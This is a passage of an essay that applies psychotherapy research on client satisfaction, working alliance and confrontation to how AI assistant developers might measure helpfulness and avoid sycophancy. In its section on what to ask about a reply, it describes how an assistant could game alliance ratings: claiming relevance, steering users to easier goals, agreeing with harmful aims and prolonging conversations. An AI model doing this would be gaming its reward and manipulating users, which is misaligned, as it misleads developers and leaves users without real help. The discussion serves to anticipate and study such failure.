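The most important objection for satisfaction is that the scales may have missed a real benefit, in which case the parents could have been right. Mordock (1997), in *The Fort Bragg Continuum of care Demonstration Project*, called the outcomes questionable. The evaluators used several measures of behaviour, emotional problems and daily functioning, so a large benefit to the children's mental health would have been hard to miss, but they could have missed a smaller benefit or one of another kind. The benefits could also have taken longer than a year to appear,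 but Bickman, Lambert and colleagues (2000), in *The Fort Bragg continuum of care for children and adolescents*, followed the children for five years and again found no clinical advantage.

The service may well have been easier to reach and better organised, which would be good reasons for parents to be satisfied with it. For a developer, Fort Bragg is closer to an A/B test than the Norwegian studies are, because it compared two versions of a service. Parents clearly preferred the more expensive version, but its clinical results were about the same. This is only one programme, but it shows that a service can have a consistent advantage in satisfaction without any advantage in outcome. It doesn't show that people prefer help that is worse for them.

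### Several ratings from one person

The halo effect is the tendency of a general impression to influence judgements of particular qualities. A client who likes her therapist may rate the therapist as more skilled, understanding and culturally aware than an observer would.

*A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) suggests how large this effect could be. It combined 18 studies in which clients rated how well their therapist dealt with cultural differences. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with measures of the therapy process, such as satisfaction, the therapist's general competence and the working alliance (the collaboration between client and therapist). Their correlation with improvement in symptoms was 0.29.

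A simple model shows how liking alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose that each of two ratings is the sum of a specific judgement and the client's general liking for the therapist, and that the specific judgements have nothing to do with each other or with the liking. Then, if both ratings vary equally:

*r* = variance due to liking / total variance of a rating

If liking accounts for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in each rating, and the qualities the ratings are supposed to measure are unrelated, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.5. For liking alone to produce a correlation of 0.75, it would have to account for three quarters of the variance in each. That seems a lot, so some of the correlation is probably real, perhaps because therapists who handle cultural differences well are also better in other ways.

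The 0.29 figure may also be too high. If clients reported their own symptoms, their general mood could have affected those answers as well. The published studies in the meta-analysis had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.28 for the unpublished dissertations, which suggests that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. The meta-analysis recommends developing ratings by outside observers, who do not share the client's feelings about the therapist.

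Developers can run into the same problem when they ask a user to rate a reply for accuracy, empathy and usefulness. The three scores may agree closely because the user liked the reply, and their sum would then be little more than a satisfaction rating. Someone who can check the facts and has no stake in the answer would be a better judge of accuracy.

### Satisfied without improving, and improved but dissatisfied

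A modest correlation still allows many individual mismatches. In the school counselling study, described helpfulness did not match measured change for 22 of the 50 young people. Some of these mismatches are due to the cut-offs, since a small difference in either score could move someone into a different category.

Clients who improve but are dissatisfied matter most to a developer who worries about flattery, because preference training would count their treatment as a failure. *When 'good outcome' does not correspond to 'good therapy'* (De Smet, Von Below and colleagues, 2021) examines four such clients from studies in Ghent and Stockholm. All four had a reliable fall in symptoms but described their therapy as disappointing. The researchers chose these cases because of the mismatch, so the study shows that it happens but not how often.

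When satisfaction and a symptom scale disagree, the scale is not automatically right. Patients who were dissatisfied even though their symptoms fell might have improved for reasons other than the therapy, or might have wanted something from it that the scale does not measure. *What too strict a method obscures* (2021) describes six cases in which comparing scores before and after treatment was misleading, and found only low to moderate agreement between scores and qualitative evaluations in general.

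Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she was wrong to shout at her teenage son. The assistant says she probably was, and suggests an apology. She gives the reply a thumbs-down, but apologises two days later, and the two of them start talking again. The frank answer may have led to the apology, in which case the thumbs-down was a mistake. But the apology may also have been her own idea, and a kinder version of the same advice might have worked as well without upsetting her. A developer would need to compare many similar conversations to tell these explanations apart.

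### Programmes that people praised and that may have harmed them

A treatment can upset people without harming them. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* defines harm as a sustained deterioration that the treatment directly causes, partly because temporary discomfort is often a necessary part of psychological change. Individual clients would find it very hard to judge whether a treatment has harmed them, because someone who feels worse afterwards might have felt worse anyway, and someone who feels better might have recovered faster without it. Researchers therefore look for harm by comparing groups in randomised trials.

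The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is the best-known example of a programme that people praised even though it seemed to have harmed them. Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, set it up in Massachusetts in the 1930s to keep boys out of crime. His team paired 650 boys by age, background and risk of delinquency, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would join. Counsellors visited the boys in the programme about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They advised the families, tutored many of the boys, took them on trips and sent about a quarter of the group to summer camps. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 506 boys in 1942.

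Thirty years after the programme ended, the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the men. Her article, *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978), reports that about two-thirds of the treated men who commented said the programme had helped them. Some thought it had kept them off the streets or taught them to get along with people. But the treated men did worse than the control group on repeat offending, alcoholism, mental illness, stress-related disease and early death. They also had less prestigious jobs and found their work less satisfying.

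The strength of the evidence of harm remains in dispute. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reviews all four follow-ups. The first two follow-ups, at three and eleven years after the programme, found no significant effect on crime in either direction. McCord's result for repeat offending applied only to men who had already committed at least one crime. According to a later reanalysis, the control boys had also started with small advantages on 19 of 20 characteristics.

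By 2017, when most of the men had died, the difference in mortality was no longer significant. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019), the risk of having died was 1.05 times as high in the treated group, with a plausible range from 0.99 to 1.11. Some criminologists have suggested that the earlier harmful effects were rather weak. The evidence that the programme did not prevent crime is much firmer. Most of the men who praised it had no way of knowing this, because each knew only how his own life had turned out with the programme.

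McCord later suspected the summer camps, where boys who were already in trouble could spend a lot of unsupervised time together and encourage each other to misbehave. If this is right, one of the more enjoyable parts of the programme caused much of the harm. But counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may have sent those who were already more likely to offend.

In single-session trauma debriefing, a counsellor meets people soon after a frightening event and has them go over what happened and how they felt. In a trial with burn patients that Jonathan Bisson and colleagues published in 1997, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who weren't debriefed. The debriefed patients had more severe burns to begin with, which may account for some of the difference.

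A Melbourne trial that Rhonda Small and colleagues published in 2000 gives better evidence of what participants thought. Midwives offered women a debriefing session after a caesarean, forceps or vacuum birth, and more than nine in ten of those who rated it said it was helpful. Six months after the birth, 17% of the debriefing group and 14% of the control group had scores that indicated depression. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish harm, but it also showed no benefit. The women may have been glad that someone listened to them, which is a good reason to offer the session but not to advertise it as a way to prevent depression.

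### When satisfaction is informative

Low satisfaction is often more useful evidence than high satisfaction, particularly when people say what was wrong. *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective* (2023) combined 51 qualitative studies covering 1,267 clients. In more than half of the studies, clients felt that a therapist had devalued them, for example by dismissing their concerns or disrespecting them. In more than a third they felt misunderstood, and in about a sixth they doubted that the therapist was listening. These are mostly faults that a therapist should correct rather than useful challenges. But the review acknowledges that some unpleasant feelings may be part of a helpful process, so a complaint doesn't prove that the advice was bad, though it is a reason to look at what happened.

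How well satisfaction tracks improvement also depends on the question. Someone who asks how to word a request for time off can see within a day or two whether it worked, and a rating given then would reflect the result. Someone who asks whether to leave their husband will take much longer to learn how the decision turned out, and will never see how the other choice would have gone. A developer could therefore give satisfaction more weight for practical requests with quick results, provided it collects the ratings after users know the result.

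Comparisons between two versions of an assistant are easier to interpret if similar people with similar problems use each one, which developers can arrange by assigning users at random. It also helps if most people respond, and if they can go elsewhere when they are unhappy. Even then, developers would need to follow up some users to learn whether the version they prefer also leads to better outcomes. This can't be determined from the Norwegian correlations because they compare patients with each other.

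Those correlations also come from a clinic where nobody was adjusting the therapists' responses to raise their scores, whereas training an assistant on satisfaction adjusts its responses for that purpose. If the assistant learns to raise its ratings by agreeing with people more, satisfaction can go up while outcomes stay the same or get worse, and the correlation that made satisfaction look like a reasonable proxy may disappear.

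## Asking about the working relationship instead

A person can like a reply that doesn't help with their problem, so a developer could instead ask whether the person and the assistant are working together on what the person wants to change. Therapists call this kind of collaboration the working alliance, and researchers have studied it for more than forty years.

### Goals, tasks and bond

The most common questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, follows a definition that the psychologist Edward Bordin proposed in the 1970s. *The alliance in mental health care* (Wampold and Flückiger, 2023) still uses the definition's three parts: agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a bond between client and clinician. Clients rate, for example, how far they and the therapist agree on what is important to work on (goals) and on the steps that would improve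 the situation (tasks), and whether they respect each other (bond).

On a satisfaction question, clients judge the service, and only the bond questions come close to that. One client may enjoy talking to a therapist every week but admit that they never settled what the therapy was for. Another may find an exercise tedious and still agree that it is the right one.

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the fifth session of a therapy for generalised anxiety. The client says the therapist is the expert and can show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanks him for his trust but replies that they need a common understanding of his situation. When they turn to the diary in which the client is supposed to record his thoughts, the client calls it silly and hard work. The therapist asks what exactly seems silly, without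 dropping the diary or insisting on it. The client gradually admits that he is afraid of taking an honest look at himself and is unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. A satisfaction rating that day might have recorded only the complaint about the diary.

Flückiger and colleagues point out that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation, and that agreement on goals does not mean the therapist automatically accepts the client's goals. An assistant that endorses whatever a user wants would produce agreement without negotiation.

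The questions do not require a long course of treatment. In *Attachment Style of Volunteer Counselors in Telephone Emergency Services Predicts Counseling Process*, trainee counsellors answered them after single phone calls, with "caller" replacing "patient" where necessary. The callers did not fill in this version, and they may have seen the calls differently.

### How closely the alliance tracks improvement

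Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent samples, totaling more than 30,000 clients. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, with a plausible range from 0.256 to 0.299. The alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes (0.278² = 0.077). If two clients were chosen at random, the one with the stronger alliance would have improved more about 59% of the time.

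This is no stronger than the correlation of 0.36 between satisfaction and improvement among the Norwegian outpatients. But those patients rated their satisfaction after treatment, when they knew how it had gone, whereas most of the alliance studies collected ratings within the first five sessions. Alliance ratings made near the end of treatment correlated more strongly with outcome than early ones did (0.30 versus 0.22, after statistical adjustment).

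Alliance ratings also correlate more strongly with outcome than satisfaction does when someone other than the client judges the outcome. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.25 when clients reported their own outcomes and 0.22 when independent observers rated them. Satisfaction was unrelated to change in the study of 199 adolescents that drew on several informants.

For therapy by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was 0.275, based on 23 samples and 1,178 clients, so the client and therapist evidently do not need to be in the same room. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* examined people's alliance with an internet programme itself, rather than with a therapist, in a randomised trial of three versions: one without human support, one with text support and one with video support. Stronger and faster-growing alliances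 predicted fewer symptoms in the video version, but there was no consistent link in the other two, which are closer to a chat assistant. The participants were functioning well and had only mild distress, so they may have had too little room to improve for a link to show.

### Whether the alliance causes improvement

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a bad relationship with their therapist, so the evidence on whether a good one causes improvement is indirect. The link between alliance and improvement could arise because clients with milder problems both form better alliances and improve more, or because clients who already feel better by the third session credit the therapist and rate the alliance more highly.

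Flückiger and colleagues looked at 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without adjustment for such factors, including clients' condition at the start and their early progress. Adjustment reduced the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. These factors seem to explain little of the link, although researchers could adjust only for the factors they had measured.

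A later analysis, *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020), followed 5,350 patients through their first seven sessions, using individual data from 17 studies in nine countries. Patients usually reported their symptoms just before a session and rated the alliance just after it. The researchers compared each patient's scores with that patient's own average, so a lasting trait such as a cheerful temperament could not produce the result.

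When patients rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own usual level, their symptoms before the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than usual, after allowing for their previous symptoms. This small effect would be about a quarter of a point for someone whose weekly symptom score is typically four points from their own average. It was somewhat larger for patients who generally reported good alliances and smaller for those with more severe symptoms.

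Symptoms also predicted the alliance. When patients arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual, they rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower at the end of that session. The larger figure does not show that symptoms affect the alliance more than the reverse, because patients rated the alliance only about 50 minutes after reporting their symptoms, but did not report symptoms again until about a week later.

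This is better evidence of causation than a single correlation across clients, but it is not an experiment, and good news outside therapy could still have improved both ratings. A better alliance probably helps a little, and feeling better probably improves the alliance. A developer should therefore expect some of an assistant's high alliance ratings to come from people who were already recovering.

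### Comparing therapists, and comparing one therapist's clients

The overall correlation mixes two comparisons. Some therapists have better alliances than others on average, and some clients of the same therapist report better alliances than others do. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, separated the two by splitting each client's rating into parts:

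Client's rating = overall average + (therapist's average − overall average) + (client's rating − therapist's average)

They analysed data from 331 clients of 80 therapists at US university counselling centres. The clients rated the alliance before their fourth session. At the start and at their last session, they also completed a questionnaire about distress and daily functioning, scored from 0 to 180, with higher scores meaning worse problems. The researchers then estimated how well each of the two differences in brackets predicted the final score, allowing for the starting score.

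Each extra point on a therapist's average alliance rating predicted a final score 0.33 points lower. An extra point in one client's rating, relative to the therapist's other clients, predicted a final score only 0.08 points lower, which could have been chance. If two therapists' averages are 20 points apart on the alliance questionnaire, which runs from 36 to 252, their clients' final scores should differ by about 6.6 points. If two clients of the same therapist give ratings 20 points apart, the expected difference is only 1.6 points.

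One likely reason is that people differ in how generously they rate anyone. A critical client may rate a good therapist lower than the therapist's other clients do, yet benefit just as much. Averaging the ratings of all a therapist's clients removes part of this difference. Baldwin and colleagues add that, with only one measurement, some clients could be rating the alliance during a rupture, a strain that the therapist may later repair. The ratings were also high, averaging about 5.9 out of 7 per question, so they bunched near the top much as satisfaction scores do.

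Baldwin and colleagues argue that early improvement cannot fully explain the alliance's link with outcome, because early improvement should also have produced a similar link among clients of the same therapist. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A lot of noise in individual ratings could hide such a link within a caseload and still largely average out in comparisons between therapists. The study also had only about four clients per therapist, and the centres had not assigned clients at random, so some therapists may have had clients who were easier to help in ways that the starting score missed.

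Later studies disagree about whether outcomes are related to differences in alliance between therapists or among patients of the same therapist. *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* (2018) notes that most earlier work pointed to differences between therapists. It adds that Marcus and colleagues analysed the same counselling-centre sample with another method in 2009 and found that both kinds of difference were related to outcome. In its own data, from 456 Swedish primary care patients and 50 therapists, only differences among patients of the same therapist had a statistically significant link with outcome. Therapists' own ratings of the alliance with particular patients showed the same pattern, which is hard to attribute to some patients being generous raters. However, therapists may also rate the alliance higher when they can see a patient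 improving.

The Swedish result leaves open whether a therapist's average matters. The estimated link was almost the same for therapists' averages (0.54) as for individual patients (0.51), ignoring the minus signs, which arise because lower distress scores are better. But there were only 50 therapists and their results differed little, so the estimate for therapists was too imprecise to rule out chance. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* conflicts more clearly with Baldwin and colleagues, because a young client's own rating predicted a good outcome and the estimate for the therapist's average was close to zero.

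The largest analysis, *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021), supports a role for therapists. It combined 152 studies and found that the strength of the correlation depended on how many patients each study had per therapist. This would be expected if differences between therapists contribute to the correlation, because these differences make up more of the variation when each therapist has few patients. The pattern remained after adjusting for who rated the alliance and the outcome, and for the type of study. But the test is indirect, because it compares whole studies. Coyne, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writes that studies that split the correlation have had mixed results, and suggests that the link may vary from one therapist to another.

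A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant can compare their average alliance ratings, much as one might compare two therapists. If the developer assigns users at random, generous and critical raters will be about equally common in both groups, and thousands of conversations give a far more precise average than four clients do. If Baldwin and colleagues are right, alliance ratings are most informative for this kind of comparison, and one user's low rating is weak evidence of whether the assistant helped that user.

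But as with satisfaction, training on the ratings could raise a version's average without improving its advice. The therapists' high averages probably reflected general skill, such as explaining a problem clearly or noticing when a client was lost. These studies also do not compare two replies to the same message. The session-by-session analysis comes closest to doing so, and it found a small effect.

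### Whether agreement matters more than the bond

If agreement on goals and tasks predicts outcomes better than the bond does, an assistant's developer should give more weight to whether a reply served the user's purpose than to whether it was warm. Two small studies of online therapy reported results for goals, tasks and bond separately. *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* compared online with face-to-face therapy for depression, and *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome* followed 40 people in online therapy for trauma. The table shows how clients' ratings correlated with improvement beyond what their starting scores would predict. A positive figure means a better rating went with more improvement. The ratings for the depression trial come from the middle of treatment.

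| Therapy and problem measured | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face: depression | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Online: depression | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Online for trauma: depression | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Online for trauma: anxiety | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Online for trauma: intrusive memories | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Online for trauma: avoidance | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| Online for trauma: being constantly on edge | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

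The bond has the lowest figure in six of the seven rows, but none of the figures in the table is statistically significant. The last five rows also describe the same 40 people, so they are not five independent results. The depression trial also compared the ratings with clients' final depression scores, adjusting for their starting scores. In that analysis, agreement on tasks had a significant correlation of 0.52 in the face-to-face group at mid-treatment, and the bond had no significant correlation in either group.

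*The working alliance in stuttering treatment* also found the strongest links for tasks and goals, and only one significant link for the bond. It warns against dismissing the bond, which stayed stable throughout treatment. If nearly everyone has a good relationship, it might be necessary for everyone and still not distinguish the people who improve from those who don't.

Evidence from coaching points the other way. In *Prospective associations between working alliance, basic psychological need satisfaction, and coaching outcome*, a survey of 181 Dutch coaching clients, the bond seemed to predict whether clients later attained their goals better than the other parts of the alliance did. But the alliance as a whole explained only 2.3% of the variance in goal attainment beyond the other factors in the analysis. This result deserves some weight because coaching clients probably resemble the average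 person asking an assistant for advice more than trauma patients do.

Goals and tasks may also be hard to tell apart. *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics* merged the two scores because they were highly correlated. A developer could reasonably combine them into one question about whether the conversation is focused on the right thing. The evidence slightly favours giving that question more weight than the bond, but it is too thin to justify ignoring the bond.

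### What to ask about a reply

Developers should ask users whether the reply addressed what they want to change, and record separately whether they felt understood. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that a colleague keeps taking credit for her work and that she wants to raise it at Thursday's meeting. The assistant replies that the colleague's behaviour is outrageous and that she has every right to be furious. She may feel understood and give the reply a thumbs-up. But if the developer asks whether the reply helped her prepare for Thursday, she will probably notice that it did not.

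A few questions could cover the three parts of the alliance. Before giving advice, the assistant asks the user what she would like to be different and saves the answer in her own words. Afterwards, she rates whether the reply addressed that goal, whether she agrees with the suggested next step and whether she felt respected. Low marks for the next step but high marks for respect may mean the assistant was kind but unhelpful, while the opposite pattern could mean it gave useful advice harshly. A single satisfaction score would not separate these cases.

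The answers are only an early signal. People can agree with a plan that turns out badly, so the developer would still need to follow up with some users.

An assistant could also learn to score well on these questions without helping. The easiest way would be to repeat the user's goal and say that the advice serves it, such as "This will help you feel confident on Thursday." People may rate the same advice more highly when the assistant tells them it is relevant. The assistant could also steer users towards goals that are easier to satisfy. If it persuades the woman that she really needs to feel calmer about her colleague, it can then comfort her and get a top score for working on an agreed goal.

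Agreement on goals can be a form of sycophancy too. If a man says he wants to prove to his wife that she is a bad mother, an assistant that helps him collect examples has agreed with him on both the goal and the task. A therapist would probably ask what he hopes will happen after he proves it, and he might give that question a low rating. A reward based on alliance ratings would favour the assistant that helped him collect examples.

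Rewarding the bond could also teach an assistant to prolong conversations, because the bond is linked to how long people stay. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) combined 11 studies with 1,301 participants and found that clients with weaker alliances were more likely to drop out, with a standardised difference of 0.55. Staying is often good in therapy, where a client who leaves early may miss most of the treatment, but someone who has got the advice they needed from an assistant has no reason to keep talking.

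Saving the user's goal before the assistant gives advice makes some of this harder, because the developer can compare the user's original words with what the assistant worked on. But people can have good reasons to change their goals during a conversation, so a mismatch is not always a fault. Someone would have to read a sample of the mismatched conversations to judge whether the user reconsidered or the assistant talked them into something easier.

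## Deciding when to challenge and when to withhold reassurance

An assistant that helps users make the changes they want will sometimes have to disagree with them about how to do it. Therapists have disagreed with clients in ways ranging from plain feedback to shouting. Much of the research on confrontation comes from treatment for drinking and drug use, because American addiction counsellors relied on harsher forms of confrontation for decades.

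### A trial with 42 problem drinkers

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session "checkup". They randomly assigned each person either to an immediate checkup, with confrontational or client-centred counselling, or to a waiting list. In client-centred counselling, the counsellor listens, reflects back what the client seems to mean and leaves decisions to the client. The same counsellors delivered both styles, and session recordings confirmed that the styles differed.

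Clients were randomly assigned to a counselling style, and those who got the confrontational one resisted more, so the style is the likely cause. The effect on drinking is less clear. People who had the checkup immediately cut down more than people on the waiting list, and their average reduction of 57% within six weeks lasted for a year. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, report reductions of 69% for the client-centred style and 41% for the confrontational one, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the three groups were equal, each had only 14 people, and a comparison of that size would more often than not miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The trial therefore doesn't establish that confrontation led to more drinking than the client-centred style, and it was far too small to show that the two styles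 work equally well.

A more often quoted result from the same study is that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers did not randomise how much counsellors confronted clients. A client who was drinking heavily and denied it would have given the counsellor more to confront, and might have gone on drinking heavily regardless. Confronting was also the only coded counsellor behaviour that predicted later drinking, and the largest of several correlations in a small sample tends to be an overestimate. Even if all 42 clients contributed to the correlation, its plausible range is about 0.43 to 0.80.

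Resistance during the sessions also predicted more drinking a year later, but people who are less ready to change may both argue more and drink more. The evidence that confrontation produces resistance is firmer. White and Miller describe a 1985 experiment by Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch in which therapists switched between a directive and a supportive style within a session, and the client's resistance rose and fell with the style. Differences between clients cannot explain that result. When a user argues with an assistant, how the assistant made its point may be part of the reason.

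### Decades of confrontation in addiction treatment

White and Miller trace the harsh style largely to Synanon, a community for people with addictions that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. In group sessions called "the Game", members attacked and ridiculed one another to strip away their defences. By the mid-1970s more than 500 American treatment programmes were modelled on Synanon. Many counsellors believed that addiction came with denial that only force could break.

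Research has not found a personality or set of defences that people with addictions share. White and Miller suggest that counsellors caused much of the denial themselves by accusing clients, which makes most people defensive, and then took the defensiveness as a reason to push harder. A paternalistic developer could likewise provoke users to object and then treat their objections as a reason to be more paternalistic.

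The table gives some of the randomised trials in White and Miller's review.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| 46 Norwegian inpatients, with or without an added encounter group | No significant difference in drinking after six months |
| Confrontational or behavioural group therapy for drinking | Dropout four times as high in the confrontational group |
| 100 Canadian offenders, with or without eight weeks of confrontational groups | No overall benefit; more reoffending among those with low self-esteem |
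| 137 older US veterans, in an empathic or a confrontational programme | Abstinence after a year more than twice as high in the empathic programme |
| Showing patients film of themselves drunk, or not | 56% dropout, against 10% without the film, and no benefit |
| Drunk drivers hearing from victims' families, or not | No effect on first offenders; more reoffending among repeat offenders |

The review covers four decades of research and reports no persuasive evidence that confrontational treatment worked. But it is a narrative review, and Miller helped develop the main alternative it recommends. Many of the trials found no difference, which is a reason not to use confrontation but isn't evidence of harm. The programmes also differed in more than their use of confrontation. For instance, the veterans' empathic programme also aimed to build self-esteem.

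Many of the people in these trials were prisoners or under court orders, and the methods included hours of hostile questioning. The trials are fairly strong evidence against accusing and humiliating people, but much weaker evidence about an assistant that tells a willing user, in two polite sentences, that their budget doesn't add up.

The review contains some support for plain feedback. Heavy drinkers cut down after receiving only a letter that compared their drinking with other people's. In a later Romanian trial, patients watched film of their own alcohol withdrawal while someone explained the symptoms, and fewer of them relapsed. However, the researcher who treated the patients also collected the follow-up data and knew who had seen the film. White and Miller propose thinking of confrontation as the goal of helping someone come face to face with their situation, and then asking how best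 to achieve it. They think an aggressive style is seldom the best way.

### Raising a conflict without accusing

Motivational interviewing, the alternative that Miller helped to develop, tries to get people to examine such conflicts for themselves. It grew out of an unexpected result. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes how Miller trained nine counsellors in behaviour therapy for problem drinkers and in empathic listening. All nine were supposed to deliver the same therapy, but after six months the share of clients who had not improved ranged from none for some counsellors to 75% for the one supervisors had ranked least empathic. White and Miller report that clients were assigned to counsellors at random, so differences between clients are unlikely to explain all of this variation, though nine counsellors are too few for a precise estimate.

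In motivational interviewing, the counsellor begins by asking what the client wants and how things stand now. If the two conflict, the counsellor describes both to the client, using the client's own words as far as possible, and asks what the client makes of them. The counsellor gives information and advice with the client's permission, and takes arguing as a sign to try something else. The method began in therapy, but Miller and Rollnick note in *Motivational Interviewing* (2023) that people in many other helping professions now use it.

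Suppose a divorced man tells an assistant that he is afraid of losing touch with his 15-year-old daughter. Later in the conversation he says that she has ignored his messages all week, so he is going to cancel their weekend together to teach her some respect. An endorsing reply might be:

"You're right to stand up for yourself. She has to learn that ignoring people has consequences."

An accusing reply might be:

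"You're punishing a child because your feelings are hurt. No wonder she doesn't answer you."

A reply in the style of motivational interviewing might be:

"A week without an answer sounds painful, especially when you're worried about losing touch. You want her to treat you with respect, and you also want to be closer to her. What do you think she'd make of it if you cancelled?"

The third reply acknowledges that he is hurt without approving the plan. It describes the conflict in terms he has already accepted, so he has less to defend himself against. He may also know something that changes the answer; for example, his daughter may have asked for a weekend to herself.

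This approach has risks. A question can imply an accusation, such as "Is that what a good father would do?" An assistant can also steer the man by choosing which of his aims to repeat. If it had mentioned his fear of losing his daughter but not his wish for respect, it would have been arguing for its own answer while appearing to ask for his. And an assistant that only asks questions can be evasive. If the man asks what it thinks, it should tell him that cancelling seems more likely to push his daughter away.

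Exploring also requires a plan that conflicts with the person's own aims, and some plans don't. A man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages may feel comfortable about it. The assistant should then say plainly that it would invade her privacy. There is also little to explore when someone has misread the dose on a medicine bottle.

### Whether it matters who challenges whom

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect. If a challenge helps some people and harms others, the average effect could be close to zero, and a developer would learn little from that average. Researchers have looked for moderators in both therapists and clients.

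*How does motivational interviewing work?* (Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson, 2005) analysed 103 recorded sessions of treatment for substance use. The researchers rated the therapists' interpersonal skill and the clients' involvement, meaning how much clients cooperated, talked about themselves and expressed emotion. Clients of more skilled therapists were more involved. The researchers also counted how often therapists did things discouraged in motivational interviewing, such as confronting or warning clients, or giving advice without permission. They expected these to put clients off.

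Overall, breaking the rules of motivational interviewing made no difference to client involvement. Among socially skilled therapists, though, it was associated with even more involvement than skill alone would predict. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *How does motivational interviewing work?*, a commentary on the study, suggests that a therapist who openly expresses concern seems more genuine than one who holds back to follow a method. Most people can tell whether someone is warning them out of concern or trying to control them.

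This result is suggestive at best. Skilled therapists seldom broke the rules, and they may have done so only with clients they could tell would take it well. In that case the warnings would be a sign of good judgement and might not have caused any of the extra involvement. Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased and that some of their measures were unreliable. They also measured only what happened in the session, so it isn't known whether the more involved clients went on to drink less. Drug and Alcohol Findings warns against reading the study as permission for shaming or sarcasm.

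A developer cannot assume that an assistant has the skill that mattered here. Models can easily produce warm sentences, but users may not take them as a sign of real concern. If they don't, a warning that a client would accept from a good therapist might sound like a lecture when it comes from an assistant.

The most studied client characteristic is reactance, a tendency to resist being told what to do. In a 2018 meta-analysis of about a dozen studies, the psychologist Larry Beutler and colleagues found that highly reactant clients generally did better with less directive therapists, who set the agenda and give instructions less often. The benefit of a good match was surprisingly large for psychotherapy, with a standardised difference of about 0.8. But that estimate rests on few studies, and Beutler's group developed the theory it supports, so we can be more confident in the direction of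 the effect than in its size.

An assistant could be less directive with a user who dislikes being told what to do by offering two or three options or asking what they have already considered. It should still correct their factual errors as often as anyone else's. An assistant that learned from this research to withhold bad news from people who argue would be most sycophantic towards the users who complain most.

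The most rigorous test in this area is a Norwegian trial of transference interpretations, which are comments that link a patient's feelings to the relationship with the therapist. Høglend, Amlo and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, give the example of a patient who gets a headache because a colleague isn't doing her share of the work. An ordinary interpretation would be that the patient finds it hard to tell the colleague this. A transference interpretation would add that the patient might also feel the therapist isn't doing enough and find that hard to say too. This is uncomfortable to raise, although it is milder than telling a patient they are wrong.

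Høglend and colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients to a year of weekly therapy with or without such comments. The same seven experienced therapists treated both groups, and they made one to three of these comments per session with the first group. The average score on the main scale of psychological functioning rose from 62.9 to 69.7 with the comments and from 63.3 to 69.4 without them, so the comments made no detectable difference on average.

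The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on patients' lifelong pattern of relationships. They expected people with a history of stable, mutual relationships to benefit most, because they seemed better able to tolerate the comments. Instead, among the 44 patients with poorer relationship histories, those who received the comments finished 3.2 points higher than those who did not, a standardised difference of 0.54. The comments had a small negative effect on patients with more mature relationships.

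The researchers chose the moderator beforehand, which makes this more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But the 3.2-point difference had a *p* value of 0.08, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The researchers had set a looser threshold than usual for these analyses, and the pattern appeared on scales rated by clinicians but not on those filled in by patients.

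A second Norwegian trial tested the same technique with depressed 16- to 18-year-olds. Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021), in *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, planned for 100 patients but included 69, and found no significant difference between the groups on their main measure. On one depression scale, the groups had similar averages at the end of treatment, 12.8 with the comments and 11.9 without. A year later the averages were 7.1 and 12.3, a standardised difference of about 0.7 in favour of the comments. Only 43 of the 69 patients had a score on that scale by then, so the difference could partly reflect which patients came back. If the difference is real, a study that stopped at the end of treatment would have missed it.

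None of this gives a developer a reliable way to decide which users to challenge. The Norwegian clinicians had strong expectations about who could cope with difficult comments, and they seem to have been wrong, even though a clinician had interviewed each patient for two hours. An assistant guessing from a few paragraphs of a user's writing is unlikely to do better. It would be safer to express disagreement in a way that most people can tolerate, and to adjust when a user reacts badly.

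### How reassurance can keep a fear going

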